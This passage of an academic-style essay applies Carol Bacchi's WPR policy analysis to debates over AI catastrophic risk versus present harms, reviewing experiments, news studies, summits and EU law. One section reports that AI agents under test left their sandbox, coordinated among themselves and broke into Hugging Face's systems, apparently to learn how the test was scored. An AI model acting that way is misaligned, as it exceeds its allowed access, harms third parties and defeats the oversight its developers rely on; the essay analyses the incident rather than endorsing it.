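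The idea of accumulating risk is the most ambitious attempt to join the two accounts. It holds that many smaller harms can weaken a society until an ordinary shock brings it down, so a catastrophe need not come from one powerful system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a severe shock such as a banking crisis strikes a country in one year out of twenty. If its institutions survive 99 shocks in 100, the yearly chance of collapse is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is about 1 per cent over twenty years. Now suppose that cloned voices, faked evidence and unaccountable automated decisions have eroded public trust, and the institutions survive only 80 shocks in 100. The yearly chance rises to 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 100, and the twenty-year chance to about 18 per cent.

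On this account, someone who fears catastrophe has a reason to care about fraud and biased software today. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that accumulating risks are already well represented in the safety papers. They ask whether current bias and future loss of control could be points on "a single continuum of power asymmetry and loss of human agency", but leave the question open. They connect this idea with Kasirzadeh's earlier work.

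The continuum is useful for forecasting, but it gives a strange reason for helping the woman in Harris's example. Her case would matter because threats like it erode trust, so it would matter less in a country with strong institutions. Someone who thinks she has a claim to protection regardless will feel that the theory misses the reason to help her. The theory also needs evidence that small harms weaken institutions as well as hurting people.

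The strongest reason for finding two problematizations is in *Artificial Power*. Brennan and colleagues say their objection to the industry's plans holds "whether or not the technology even works well". They want people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, instead of whether ChatGPT is useful. If a perfect test proved every AI model harmless, it would resolve the concern of those who signed the extinction statement, but almost all of Brennan and colleagues' argument would still stand. If a democratic public body took over all the laboratories, most of the AI Now Institute's demands would be met, but a person who feared loss of control would still want to know whether the public laboratories were any better at controlling their models.

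By that test there are two questions, one about how dangerous the systems are and one about who should have the power to build and use them. But these questions don't divide the camps neatly. Khlaaf asks about danger and Brennan about power, though both have worked at the same institute. The pause letter raises both questions in one paragraph, asking whether we should risk losing control of civilization and then objecting to leaving the decision to technology executives.

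The two camps can therefore agree on a policy while disagreeing about the problem it addresses. Both support outside audits of AI companies, and a legislature could pass an audit law with votes from each. If an auditor then examined a new model thoroughly and found it safe, that would settle the concern of people who wanted the audit because they feared the model. Those who wanted it as a check on the company would want to know who could still refuse the model, and on what grounds.

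## Whether the way a problem is represented has measurable effects

The two camps also disagree about whether talk of extinction takes attention, money and regulation away from people whom AI already harms. Critics of the catastrophic-risk camp say it does. Bacchi's fifth question concerns effects of this kind. She doesn't treat effects as measurable, but the critics' claim is causal and could be false.

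The claim spread in mid-2023. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

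*Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, which Marsh wrote for AlgorithmWatch after the Bletchley summit, describes how the crowding out might work. If governments test models only for frontier dangers, they lose the chance to examine how developers collect data and treat the people who label it. Marsh also points out that technology companies spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI spends roughly €2 million a year. But the companies lobby about many things besides catastrophe, so the difference doesn't show that talk of catastrophe had any effect.

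### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI makes the public less concerned about its present harms. They recruited 10,800 people for three studies through the online panel Prolific between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

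Participants in three treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

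The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value, which is corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, indicates how easily chance could produce such a result. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
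| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, the changes for immediate harm would be negative. Only one is, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. That alone doesn't justify dismissing it, but Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt because it found a small rise. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent interval for that rise of about −0.2 to +0.4, which leaves little room for a fall as large as the one in Study 2. A difference in method might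 matter here, since participants in Study 2 each rated a single randomly chosen statement about immediate harm, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

Participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and rated immediate harms as more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. This fits the rival hypothesis stated in the title of a forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, although the effect weakened in Study 3. The post's statement that the distraction claim "simply is not true" goes too far. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

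The experiments have two important limits. First, participants read five headlines once and answered in the same survey, whereas newspaper readers may see such stories for months. Second, someone using a rating scale can give both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks in the first two studies, and asked about support for AI policies in the second, but they base their argument on the ratings.

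Study 3 was partly a replication by the same team. The closest thing to an outside check is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. They work for advocacy and communications organizations, which have a practical interest in finding messages that work. They also compared how well messages worked, rather than testing whether a message about one subject reduces concern about another.

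If talk of extinction has little effect on the public, it can hardly be distracting them. Any crowding out of other concerns would then have to happen among the people who set agendas and budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but don't settle the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

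### What newspapers printed

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used GPT-4o to classify the harms described. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 50.6 per cent mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 per cent mentioned legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent, and environmental risks, the least common category, in 1.86 per cent.

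Extinction therefore did not dominate the news. But GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about categories, and the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and dead links. The figures also combine almost three years, so they can't show whether discrimination received less coverage once extinction became a story.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a small study of change over time, examined 74 opinion pieces about AI that leading Swedish newspapers had published by October 2023. Of these, 31 discussed short-term risks, 11 discussed long-term risks, and 32 discussed no risk. Pieces on short-term risks increased most after the release of ChatGPT. Politicians wrote none of the pieces on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

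The material includes the distraction claim itself. One of the researchers had co-written a piece in *Göteborgs-Posten* whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and one of the other two coders classified it. The piece appeared in February 2023, a month before the pause letter, so at least in Sweden the complaint came before the events that critics usually cite for it.

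### Legislation and the missing comparison

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into four claimed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and draws legislators' attention to future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harm.

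The argument often fails at the second step. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than fear of extinction. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy already dominated policy debates while playing down risks. On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, and to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Swoboda's coauthor Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he isn't neutral, but readers can check the examples.

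President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The order contained measures on both bias and dangerous models, so revoking it removed both. This suggests that people who want fewer rules of any kind sometimes oppose both causes.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, an official worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which may do little about loss of control. The researchers also treat continued or growing attention to present harms as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract from them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show how much attention would have grown without that talk. Suppose, with invented figures, that legislators in two American states each introduce 10 bills a year on harms such as biased hiring software. ChatGPT becomes equally popular in both states,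 but only the first state's politicians hear a great deal about extinction. A year later, the first state has 14 such bills and the second has 18. Attention to present harms has grown in both, but without the talk of extinction, the first state might also have had 18 bills.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat attention to catastrophe as proof that other AI problems have lost attention or money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that challenges one of the main arguments for existential risk, lists the Bletchley summit, SB 1047 and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute as signs of that argument's influence on policy. These are signs of influence, but a donor who gives money to prevent extinction might otherwise have given it to malaria research or kept it, rather than funding work on other AI problems.

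### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The series of international AI summits allows a rough test. If talk of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms, those harms should have received more attention when governments lost interest in catastrophe.

At Bletchley in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered effects on society, including democracy and fairness. This is some evidence that attention to some risks crowds out attention to others, since the subjects competed for a fixed number of seats and hours. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming more than on habitat loss. That reply is fair for biological weapons but weaker for biased software, because companies sell that across borders too.

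The Seoul summit of May 2024 is mixed evidence. Companies signed commitments on frontier safety there, but governments had widened the agenda to "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI.

In February 2025 France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. The final statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and covered work and the environment. This looks like the recovery predicted by the claim that concern about catastrophe crowds out other issues, but much of the attention that had gone to catastrophe went to investment and competition. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and the British government complained that the statement did not address national security enough.

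India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, around the themes of people, planet and progress. These themes fit the objection in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that neither the existential framing nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do to people in the Global South. By then, the focus on frontier AI at Bletchley looked more like a temporary emphasis than a permanent change to the agenda. But a summit's themes don't commit anyone to a law, so New Delhi is weak evidence that people harmed by AI gained any protection.

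### A new name for an institute

A few days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would study serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the crowding-out claim, because officials named a present harm and set it aside in the same announcement that kept weapons on the list. It supports only part of the claim, however, because fraud and child sexual abuse are also present harms and they stayed on the list. Officials prioritised crime and security over fairness, rather than future harms over present ones.

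The announcement also dropped the word "safety", which the catastrophic-risk camp had done most to promote. That camp would have had little reason to ask for the change if it had been steering the government. Bias may instead have lost its place because ministers wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington. The renaming still matters, because a researcher who wants the institute's help with a biased benefits system now has to present it as a security problem.

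### Europe's postponed duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring software were due to apply from August 2026, but that summer EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for the other ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). Meanwhile, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect.

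Together, these facts favour the crowding-out claim, because the rules about powerful models went ahead while the rules about employers and job applicants were delayed. If hiring software unfairly rejects someone in the autumn of 2026, that person has to wait about sixteen months longer for the Act's protection, which is a lived effect of the delay, whatever caused it.

But the legislators had a reason for the delay unrelated to catastrophe. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden on European business. The high-risk duties affect many employers, banks and manufacturers in Europe, while the duties on the most capable models affect a handful of developers, most of them American. Politicians who care about European industry would postpone the high-risk duties and keep the others even if nobody had mentioned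 extinction.

The same amending law also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. This is clear evidence against the simple form of the claim. Legislators who had supposedly lost interest in present harm prohibited the kind of abuse that Kamala Harris described at the time of Bletchley, and the ban applies earlier than the high-risk duties. Perhaps legislators act on present harms with an obvious victim and wrongdoer in any political climate, but tend to neglect harms visible only in statistics, such as a hiring tool that rejects slightly too many older applicants.

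### The developer as responsible expert

Discourse studies often claim a subtler effect, which is that a company that warns about the dangers of its own product may come to look like the natural authority on how to control it. Bacchi would call this a subjectification effect. *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial* (Molina Avila, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, makes this argument about OpenAI, using Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, two interviews from the same year, and the safety pages of the company's website in June 2024.

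Molina Avila finds that OpenAI describes both enormous benefits and enormous dangers, and in doing so presents itself as the careful party. She also finds that it spreads responsibility around. Altman told the senators that companies like his bear a lot of responsibility, "but tool users do as well". Her most useful evidence is a remark by a senator at the hearing, who called it historic that companies were in effect telling the government "Stop me before I innovate again". If he meant it sincerely, one powerful person had accepted OpenAI's portrayal of itself as careful.

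The dissertation claims more than its evidence can support. Molina Avila mostly writes that OpenAI's emphasis "may" or "could" draw attention from present harms, but in the conclusion she states outright that the company is "influencing societal understanding and policy-making". She didn't study voters or legislative drafts, and she recommends that other researchers examine the impact. Her table of codes lists 54 references to future AI scenarios but has no category for present harms, so readers can't compare how often the texts discuss each. Altman also testified that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs", which is a near-term harm.

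California's SB 53 is better evidence that legislators have accepted developers as experts, since it lets developers set the thresholds at which their own models count as dangerous. But legislators may have deferred to developers because developers know the most about the models, rather than because of how the companies described themselves.

### A study that could find an effect

Reading a text can show what someone wrote and which subjects they left out, but not what readers did afterwards or what they would have done if the text had been different. When a company warns of catastrophe and a legislature then passes a law about catastrophe, the warning may have caused the law, the company may have been responding to legislators who were already worried, or both may have been reacting to a new model. The text could be the same in all three cases, so reading it can't establish which one happened.

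A dated series of texts can provide somewhat more evidence. If Anderljung and colleagues define "frontier AI" in July 2023 and legislators with no connection to them use the category two years later, that is good evidence that the category spread, but not that it left anyone less protected.

To test for crowding out, researchers could repeat the Hoes and Gilardi experiment on people who set agendas. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and most have staff who read briefings. The researchers would randomly assign each office to receive a briefing on catastrophic risk, hiring software, or a subject unrelated to AI. They would then ask each office to divide 100 hours of committee time among a dozen subjects, including some unrelated to AI. Because the hours are limited, an office could not give every subject high priority, as it could if it rated each one out of ten.

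If offices that read about catastrophe gave fewer hours to hiring software than offices that read the unrelated briefing, that would support the critics' claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people harmed by AI. If they took the hours from road safety instead, talk of catastrophe would still draw attention away from another problem, but not from those people. The researchers should also check the committees' real agendas six months later, because it is easy to reassign hours that are only hypothetical. Many offices would ignore the request, and those that answered might be unusually interested in AI.

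An experiment of this kind would miss slow effects, such as which experts a ministry hires. To study those effects, a researcher would need the records of a particular decision. The drafts of the Bletchley agenda would be a good place to start, because they might show whether anyone proposed a second session on fairness and, if so, what the organizers wrote when they turned it down.

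## Whether the analysis implies that AI risk is not real

Bacchi doesn't say that the dangers of AI exist only in the policies that mention them. But a reader who learns that policies "constitute" problems may conclude this, and some of her sentences seem to allow it. The conclusion would suit people who want to dismiss either the danger or the method.

### "There are no 'problems' per se"

Bacchi's statement in *Governing AI* that there are no "problems" per se, "only problem representations," is the one most likely to be misread as denying AI risk. In context, she is telling researchers to start their analysis from a "solution" and to put both "problem" and "solution" in quotation marks as a reminder. A researcher who begins by accepting that Europe has a problem of "risky AI" has let the European Commission define her subject.

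On this reading, the sentence is about what makes something a particular kind of problem. An earthquake (not Bacchi's example) can destroy a town whether or not anyone has a policy on it. It becomes a problem of building codes, or of poverty, when somebody proposes a response.

Some of Bacchi's other remarks go further. In her 2022 lecture, she says that there is no such thing as a "problem" pure and simple. She bases this on an "ontology of becoming", the view that things have no fixed existence apart from the practices that make them. In *Troubling "problems"*, she questions the theorist Irit Rogoff's call for people to "inhabit" problems, because Rogoff seems to treat those problems as "real" conditions.

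The lecture's examples include nation-states and borders, which suit the theory well. Europe's Schengen border consists partly of health records and employment registers, and if every official and employer stopped treating it as a border, it would no longer exist. But a nerve agent would still kill people if everyone stopped treating it as a poison. The theory can't explain those deaths, though it can help explain why a government polices laboratories but not pesticide dealers.

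Climate change is a parallel case. In *WPR and Climate Change*, Bacchi discusses Christiansen and Lund's study of how companies' sustainability reports define the companies' own climate impacts through the solutions they propose. If a retailer proposes more efficient delivery vans, its report represents the problem as fuel burnt on the road and leaves out the emissions from making the goods. That omission matters only because those emissions also warm the atmosphere, whatever the report contains. An analyst who points to a silence usually relies on something real that the text left out.

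### Fire insurance and Mitchell Dean

In the same entry on AI, Bacchi cites Mitchell Dean for the view that "There is no such thing as risk in reality". Dean defines risk as a way of ordering reality so that people can govern it. This definition assumes that reality and the events in it exist, so Dean can accept that bad things happen while denying that "a risk" is another thing in the world alongside them.

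Fire insurance illustrates this. Suppose a town has 1,000 timber houses and 4,000 brick houses, each worth £250,000, and four of each kind burn down every year. If the insurer treats the two kinds separately, the expected yearly loss is £1,000 for a timber house and £250 for a brick one. If it puts them all in one class, the expected loss is £400 for every house. The calculated "fire risk" of a timber house falls from £1,000 to £400, although the house is the same and eight houses still burn down each year.

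The insurer chose the classes, and that choice determines who pays. Over time it may even change the number of fires, if owners who pay more buy alarms. Dean's point is right about all of this, but it doesn't imply that fires are any rarer or that a timber house is safe.

His point is stronger for AI catastrophes, because nobody has a yearly count of them. A forecaster has to choose what to compare them with, perhaps nuclear accidents or earlier computer failures, and the estimate may depend heavily on that choice. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

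### Further than Foucault

Foucault denied both that a problematization represents an object that already existed and that discourse creates one from nothing. In *Why Study Problematizations?*, Bacchi placed him between realism and idealism. On her reading, he accepts that people are regulating something "real", but it becomes "madness" only through their practices.

Foucault also thought that difficulties prompt people to start asking questions. Bacchi (2018), in *governmentality and wpr*, quotes his account of those difficulties and disagrees with it, writing that the problematizations she studies "are not driven by pre-existing changes in social conditions". She also holds that every policy contains a problematization, whereas Dean called them relatively rare because he looked for moments when people call governing into question.

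Bacchi has a good case that problematizations are numerous, since a routine change to a licence fee implies a problem just as a crisis measure does. She sets aside the difficulties that prompt policies because, she says, this gives analysts more room to contest how policies constitute problems. She does go further than Foucault here, but her argument supports only a choice about what to study. It gives no ground for thinking that nothing prompted a policy. In *On Problematization*, by contrast, Barnett wants analysts to clarify the situations "to which problems are a response".

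Bacchi criticizes the criminologist David Garland for using rising crime rates in his analysis without examining the category "crime". Her criticism shows both the value and the limits of her position. It is a fair warning, since a crime rate can rise because the police record more offences. Counts of AI incidents could rise for a similar reason, now that California makes developers report some of them. But a crime rate can also rise because more people are being robbed, and a researcher would have to ask victims to find out which has happened.

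### The realists

Critical realists hold that the world exists independently of what people think about it, and that people's knowledge of it always depends on their time and culture. Bacchi discusses this view in two entries. The 2019 entry, *wpr and critical realism*, quotes Margaret Archer and colleagues, who make both claims and describe the first as the "relatively autonomous existence of social reality".

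Much of the realist literature that Bacchi responds to borrows from WPR rather than attacking it. Windle and colleagues studied how private health funds were moving into primary care in Australia. They applied WPR and realism separately to examine different parts of the policy, while acknowledging that scholars had called the two incompatible. Bacchi asks whether this can be done and what might be lost by doing it. She doesn't object to using several theories, but she warns against a "pick and mix" approach that ignores what each one assumes.

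*Power, causality and normativity* (Sayer, 2012) poses a more direct challenge, though its target is Foucault. It examines the theory of causation in studies of power and their treatment of power's normative side, both of which are usually left implicit. Both points apply to WPR, since "lived effects" sounds causal and calling an effect "deleterious" is a judgement.

Bacchi replies to realism by asking about its political effects. Following John Law, she argues that scholars who treat "nation-states" as given help keep them in place. She also thinks the realists' interest in mechanisms that work through people's behaviour can encourage governments to hold individuals responsible for their own health.

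Both effects are possible, but neither counts against realism as a theory, because a true belief can have bad political effects. Bacchi's reply also relies on the kind of claim it is meant to question. If realism does shift blame on to patients, it does so whether or not anyone has written a policy about realism. Her answer to the charge of relativism, that problem representations differ in their effects, relies on the same kind of claim. Rönnblom and Edwards say that WPR has a "non-foundational ontology" in which producing a problem means producing "reality", but they do not resolve this difficulty.

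The way Windle and colleagues work in practice seems better than either side's theory. A researcher can use WPR to study what a policy assumes and use other methods to find out what happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to stay inside the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August.

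METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated independently. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

These events depended on a policy in the sense that the agents were there only because OpenAI had decided to test whether its models could do dangerous things to computers. The policy helped cause the break-in, but what happened was a break-in regardless of how OpenAI classified it. Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had classified it at all.

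Descriptions of the incident, however, can carry assumptions about its cause. A headline in *Fortune* that August called it a "rogue AI attack", and the word "rogue" implies that the fault lies in the agents. METR's finding about the scoring also fits a less dramatic description, in which the agents pursued a high score and the test failed to contain them. Bacchi's entry on realism describes a similar dispute over Kevin Stenson's study of community safety in England's Thames Valley. Wendy Larner objected that Stenson used terms such as "white flight" as plain descriptions when they already contained a theory of what had caused the trouble.

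Nobody seems to have published a WPR study of what followed, so these readings are the author's own. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this part of training, developers reward a model for good results. The pause implies that the problem arises while the company is making the model. Closer monitoring, another of OpenAI's measures, implies that staff couldn't see what the agents were doing. Monitoring alone doesn't change the agents' abilities, and it makes the people watching them responsible for catching the next attempt.

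The pause may not have been only about Hugging Face. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach a "critical" level of capability, and that it had stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. That measure implies that the problem is the next model's capabilities, which would be worrying even if no agent had left a test.

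In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. An inquiry into a company implies that its conduct is the problem and that legislators don't yet know enough about that conduct. Under this reading executives have to answer, whereas under the others engineers do.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry does not appear to be a response to the Hugging Face break-in, since Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Reuters confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, and it covers the whole industry, including Anthropic. The commission enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so its involvement suggests a concern with how AI companies treat the public, although the existence of an inquiry reveals little about what the commission is looking for. An analyst who listed the inquiry as a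 reaction to the break-in would be basing a problem representation on a link she had invented.

So one undisputed event led to measures directed at training, supervision and the company's conduct. None of these measures follows from the event alone. For example, OpenAI could have rebuilt its test environment without pausing anything, or Congress could have made developers pay for any damage their agents do.

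### What a history can do to a probability

WPR can show that a classification or a remedy could have been different. It may also change a reasonable person's estimate of the danger, depending on where that estimate came from.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next generation of models could enable a mass-casualty attack (the figures here are invented). Governments then classify such models as a catastrophic risk. She believes governments are three times as likely to do this if the danger is real than if it is not. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent.

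Now a genealogy persuades her that governments would have adopted the category in any case, because it was convenient and the companies were already using it. The classification is no longer evidence about the danger, so her estimate falls back to the original 10 per cent, but no lower. If METR's findings also raised her estimate, the genealogy gives her no reason to reverse that increase, because those findings record what agents did.

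The argument works in the other direction too. If a government's silence about some danger had reassured her, and a history then showed that officials had kept quiet for fear of scaring investors, her estimate should go back up. In both cases the history removes a reason for her estimate, and she has to find a better one because the history can't establish the 10 per cent figure.

The Hugging Face evidence makes it hard to deny that agents may act outside the bounds their developers set. But it is much less direct evidence about extinction, which would require many further things to go wrong.

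Some critics of the catastrophic-risk camp conclude too quickly from an idea's social history that the idea is false. The preprint *Humanity in the Age of AI*, for example, dismisses the existential-risk thesis as a distraction. But extinction could be likely even if talk of it serves large companies. A smoke alarm seller profits from people's fear of fire, which is a reason to check his figures, but that doesn't make fires any less likely. The preprint's other charge, that the thesis is speculative, does bear on whether the danger is real, but it needs evidence about AI systems. Scott avoids the mistake, since his argument about who controls AI would hold whether or not the systems are dangerous.

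The opposite mistake is to treat a proven danger as an answer to the analysis. Questions about wording still matter after the break-in, though someone might reasonably lose patience with them. The measures that followed compete for the same engineers' time, and at least some of them may address the wrong fault, which does more harm when the danger is more serious. If the test environment was the weak point, pausing training for two weeks does little about it. If the agents had learned to pursue a score by any means, a better test environment mainly moves the trouble elsewhere.

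### Whose standards?

WPR analysts criticize policies, so a reader can ask what standard they use. Rönnblom and Edwards list "the refusal of any normative or political position" among WPR's distinguishing features, and find it in some tension with feminism. They raise a version of the question May asked about Koopman's genealogies.

Bacchi rejects the description. In *wpr and normatively* (2019), she repeats the statement from her 2009 book that WPR "takes the side of those who are harmed". She now prefers the word "deleterious" to "harmful" because it leaves more room for subtle or unexpected effects. Sayer, by contrast, argues that social science needs "thick ethical concepts", words like "cruel" that describe and condemn at once.

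Her fullest reply is in *wpr and normativity* (2026). Following the philosopher Mark Kelly, she distinguishes "broad value commitments" from prescription, or saying what ought to be done. She writes that WPR has such commitments but does not prescribe, because reform programmes often adopt questionable premises and can hurt the groups they are meant to help. She adds that in all of the nearly 1,000 applications of WPR she has listed, the researchers express a commitment such as equality, inclusion or better treatment for a marginalized group.

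That is good evidence about the people who use WPR but weaker evidence about the method. An AI company could apply the same questions to California's SB 53. It might report that the law treats engineers as suspects and leaves out patients who would have benefited from an earlier release of a medical model. The questions would not prevent this. Only the commitment to the people who are harmed could, and the company would claim to share that commitment.

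Bacchi draws on Niko Kolodny to answer the philosophical form of the objection. Jürgen Habermas had called Foucault a "cryptonormativist", someone who secretly relies on the norms he publicly rejects. Kolodny replied that criticism is always normative, and that the later Foucault resisted only the demand for a normative theory. Bacchi agrees, and defends what she calls a doubled strategy, in which a researcher affirms justice or equality while leaving the meaning of the word open. She and Joan Eveline did something similar when they wrote "women" with or without quotation marks, depending on what the political situation required. The strategy is coherent, and most people who care about justice also argue about what it means.

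Declining to prescribe is harder to defend when somebody has to decide. In the 2022 lecture, Bacchi says the aim is to help make judgement possible, or, in a phrase she takes from Thomas Osborne, to "sow the seeds of judgement". According to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and then restarted it. Both continuing the pause and ending it were decisions. A WPR analyst could have told the decision-makers that a pause treats training as the problem, and asked who would watch the agents afterwards. The decision-makers would still have needed to estimate how likely another break-in was and to judge how much danger a company may impose on outsiders who never agreed to it.

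Siding with those who are harmed helps somewhat with the second point, since Hugging Face was plainly harmed. It helps less with catastrophes that may never happen. Their victims would include nearly everyone, while the people harmed by a long pause are easier to identify and may include patients waiting for a treatment that AI could help find. An analyst has to know how likely the catastrophe is before deciding which group needs defending.

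## Applying the questions to the analyst, human or machine

A sceptic can object that a WPR analyst will find whatever problem she is looking for. For example, six companies promised four layers of checks in the White House accord, and two analysts could apply Question 1 to these promises and reach different answers. One concludes that the accord represents the problem as a lack of control inside the companies. The other, who distrusts the companies, concludes that it represents government regulation as the problem and self-policing as the way to avoid it.

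WPR addresses this in Step 7, in which analysts apply the questions to their own conclusions. The second analyst would have to ask what her reading presupposes, and she would find that it depends on a belief about why the companies signed that doesn't come from the four promises. In *Applying WPR to WPR*, Bacchi (2023) admits that WPR treats other people's claims to truth with suspicion while starting from a knowledge claim of its own, that a proposal reveals what its maker finds problematic. She also relies on Step 7 to manage this tension, because it opens WPR's own claims to question.

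The weakness is that analysts are assessing their own work. When Bacchi applied the questions to WPR, she listed her critics' complaints fairly, including that it offers too little on structural oppression and is of little use to reformers. At Step 7, she asked what she, as the critic, might have missed. Her answer was a merit of WPR, its determination to disrupt the power effects it creates. An outsider would probably have given a less flattering answer.

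Step 7 also tests assumptions more than accuracy. An analyst can be perfectly candid about her politics and still misread a clause.

### What users of WPR get wrong

Rönnblom and Edwards count around 19,000 citations of WPR, half of them since 2020. They think its ready-made questions explain much of its popularity and much of its misuse. Because the questions are clear, people treat them as a recipe and skip the theory behind them. Their analysis then typically stops at the problem a policy states.

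If that is the usual mistake, the sceptic is wrong about most users, who more often copy the policy's account of itself than invent a problem to suit themselves. Invention is more likely among experienced critics, who already expect a government or company to be hiding something in particular.

The evidence is thin, though. Rönnblom and Edwards rely on their own experience and decline to give published examples because they consider it un-feminist and contrary to WPR to "name-and-shame". That is courteous, but it means that nobody can check how common the mistake is. Their own search found 58 items mentioning WPR or Bacchi in one journal, *Critical Policy Studies*. Two people could read those that use the method in a few weeks and count how many make the mistake.

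They also report that researchers keep adding questions, for example about spatial relations or strategies for change, and they welcome this. But an added question steers the result, because an analyst who asks, for instance, what spaces a policy produces will almost certainly find some.

### Step 7 and a review of AI risk

Step 7 may work better when someone other than the original analyst applies it. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine the "tacit assumptions" behind scenarios in which AI escapes human control. They don't use WPR, but they ask something close to Question 2 and, in looking for what the scenarios ignore, something close to Question 4. No published study seems to have applied Step 7 to their work before this report.

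They searched two large scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024 for papers in English that were mainly about existential risk and AI's part in it. The search produced 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. After reading the abstracts, they kept 110 papers to read in full, then dropped 29 that failed the criteria, leaving 81.

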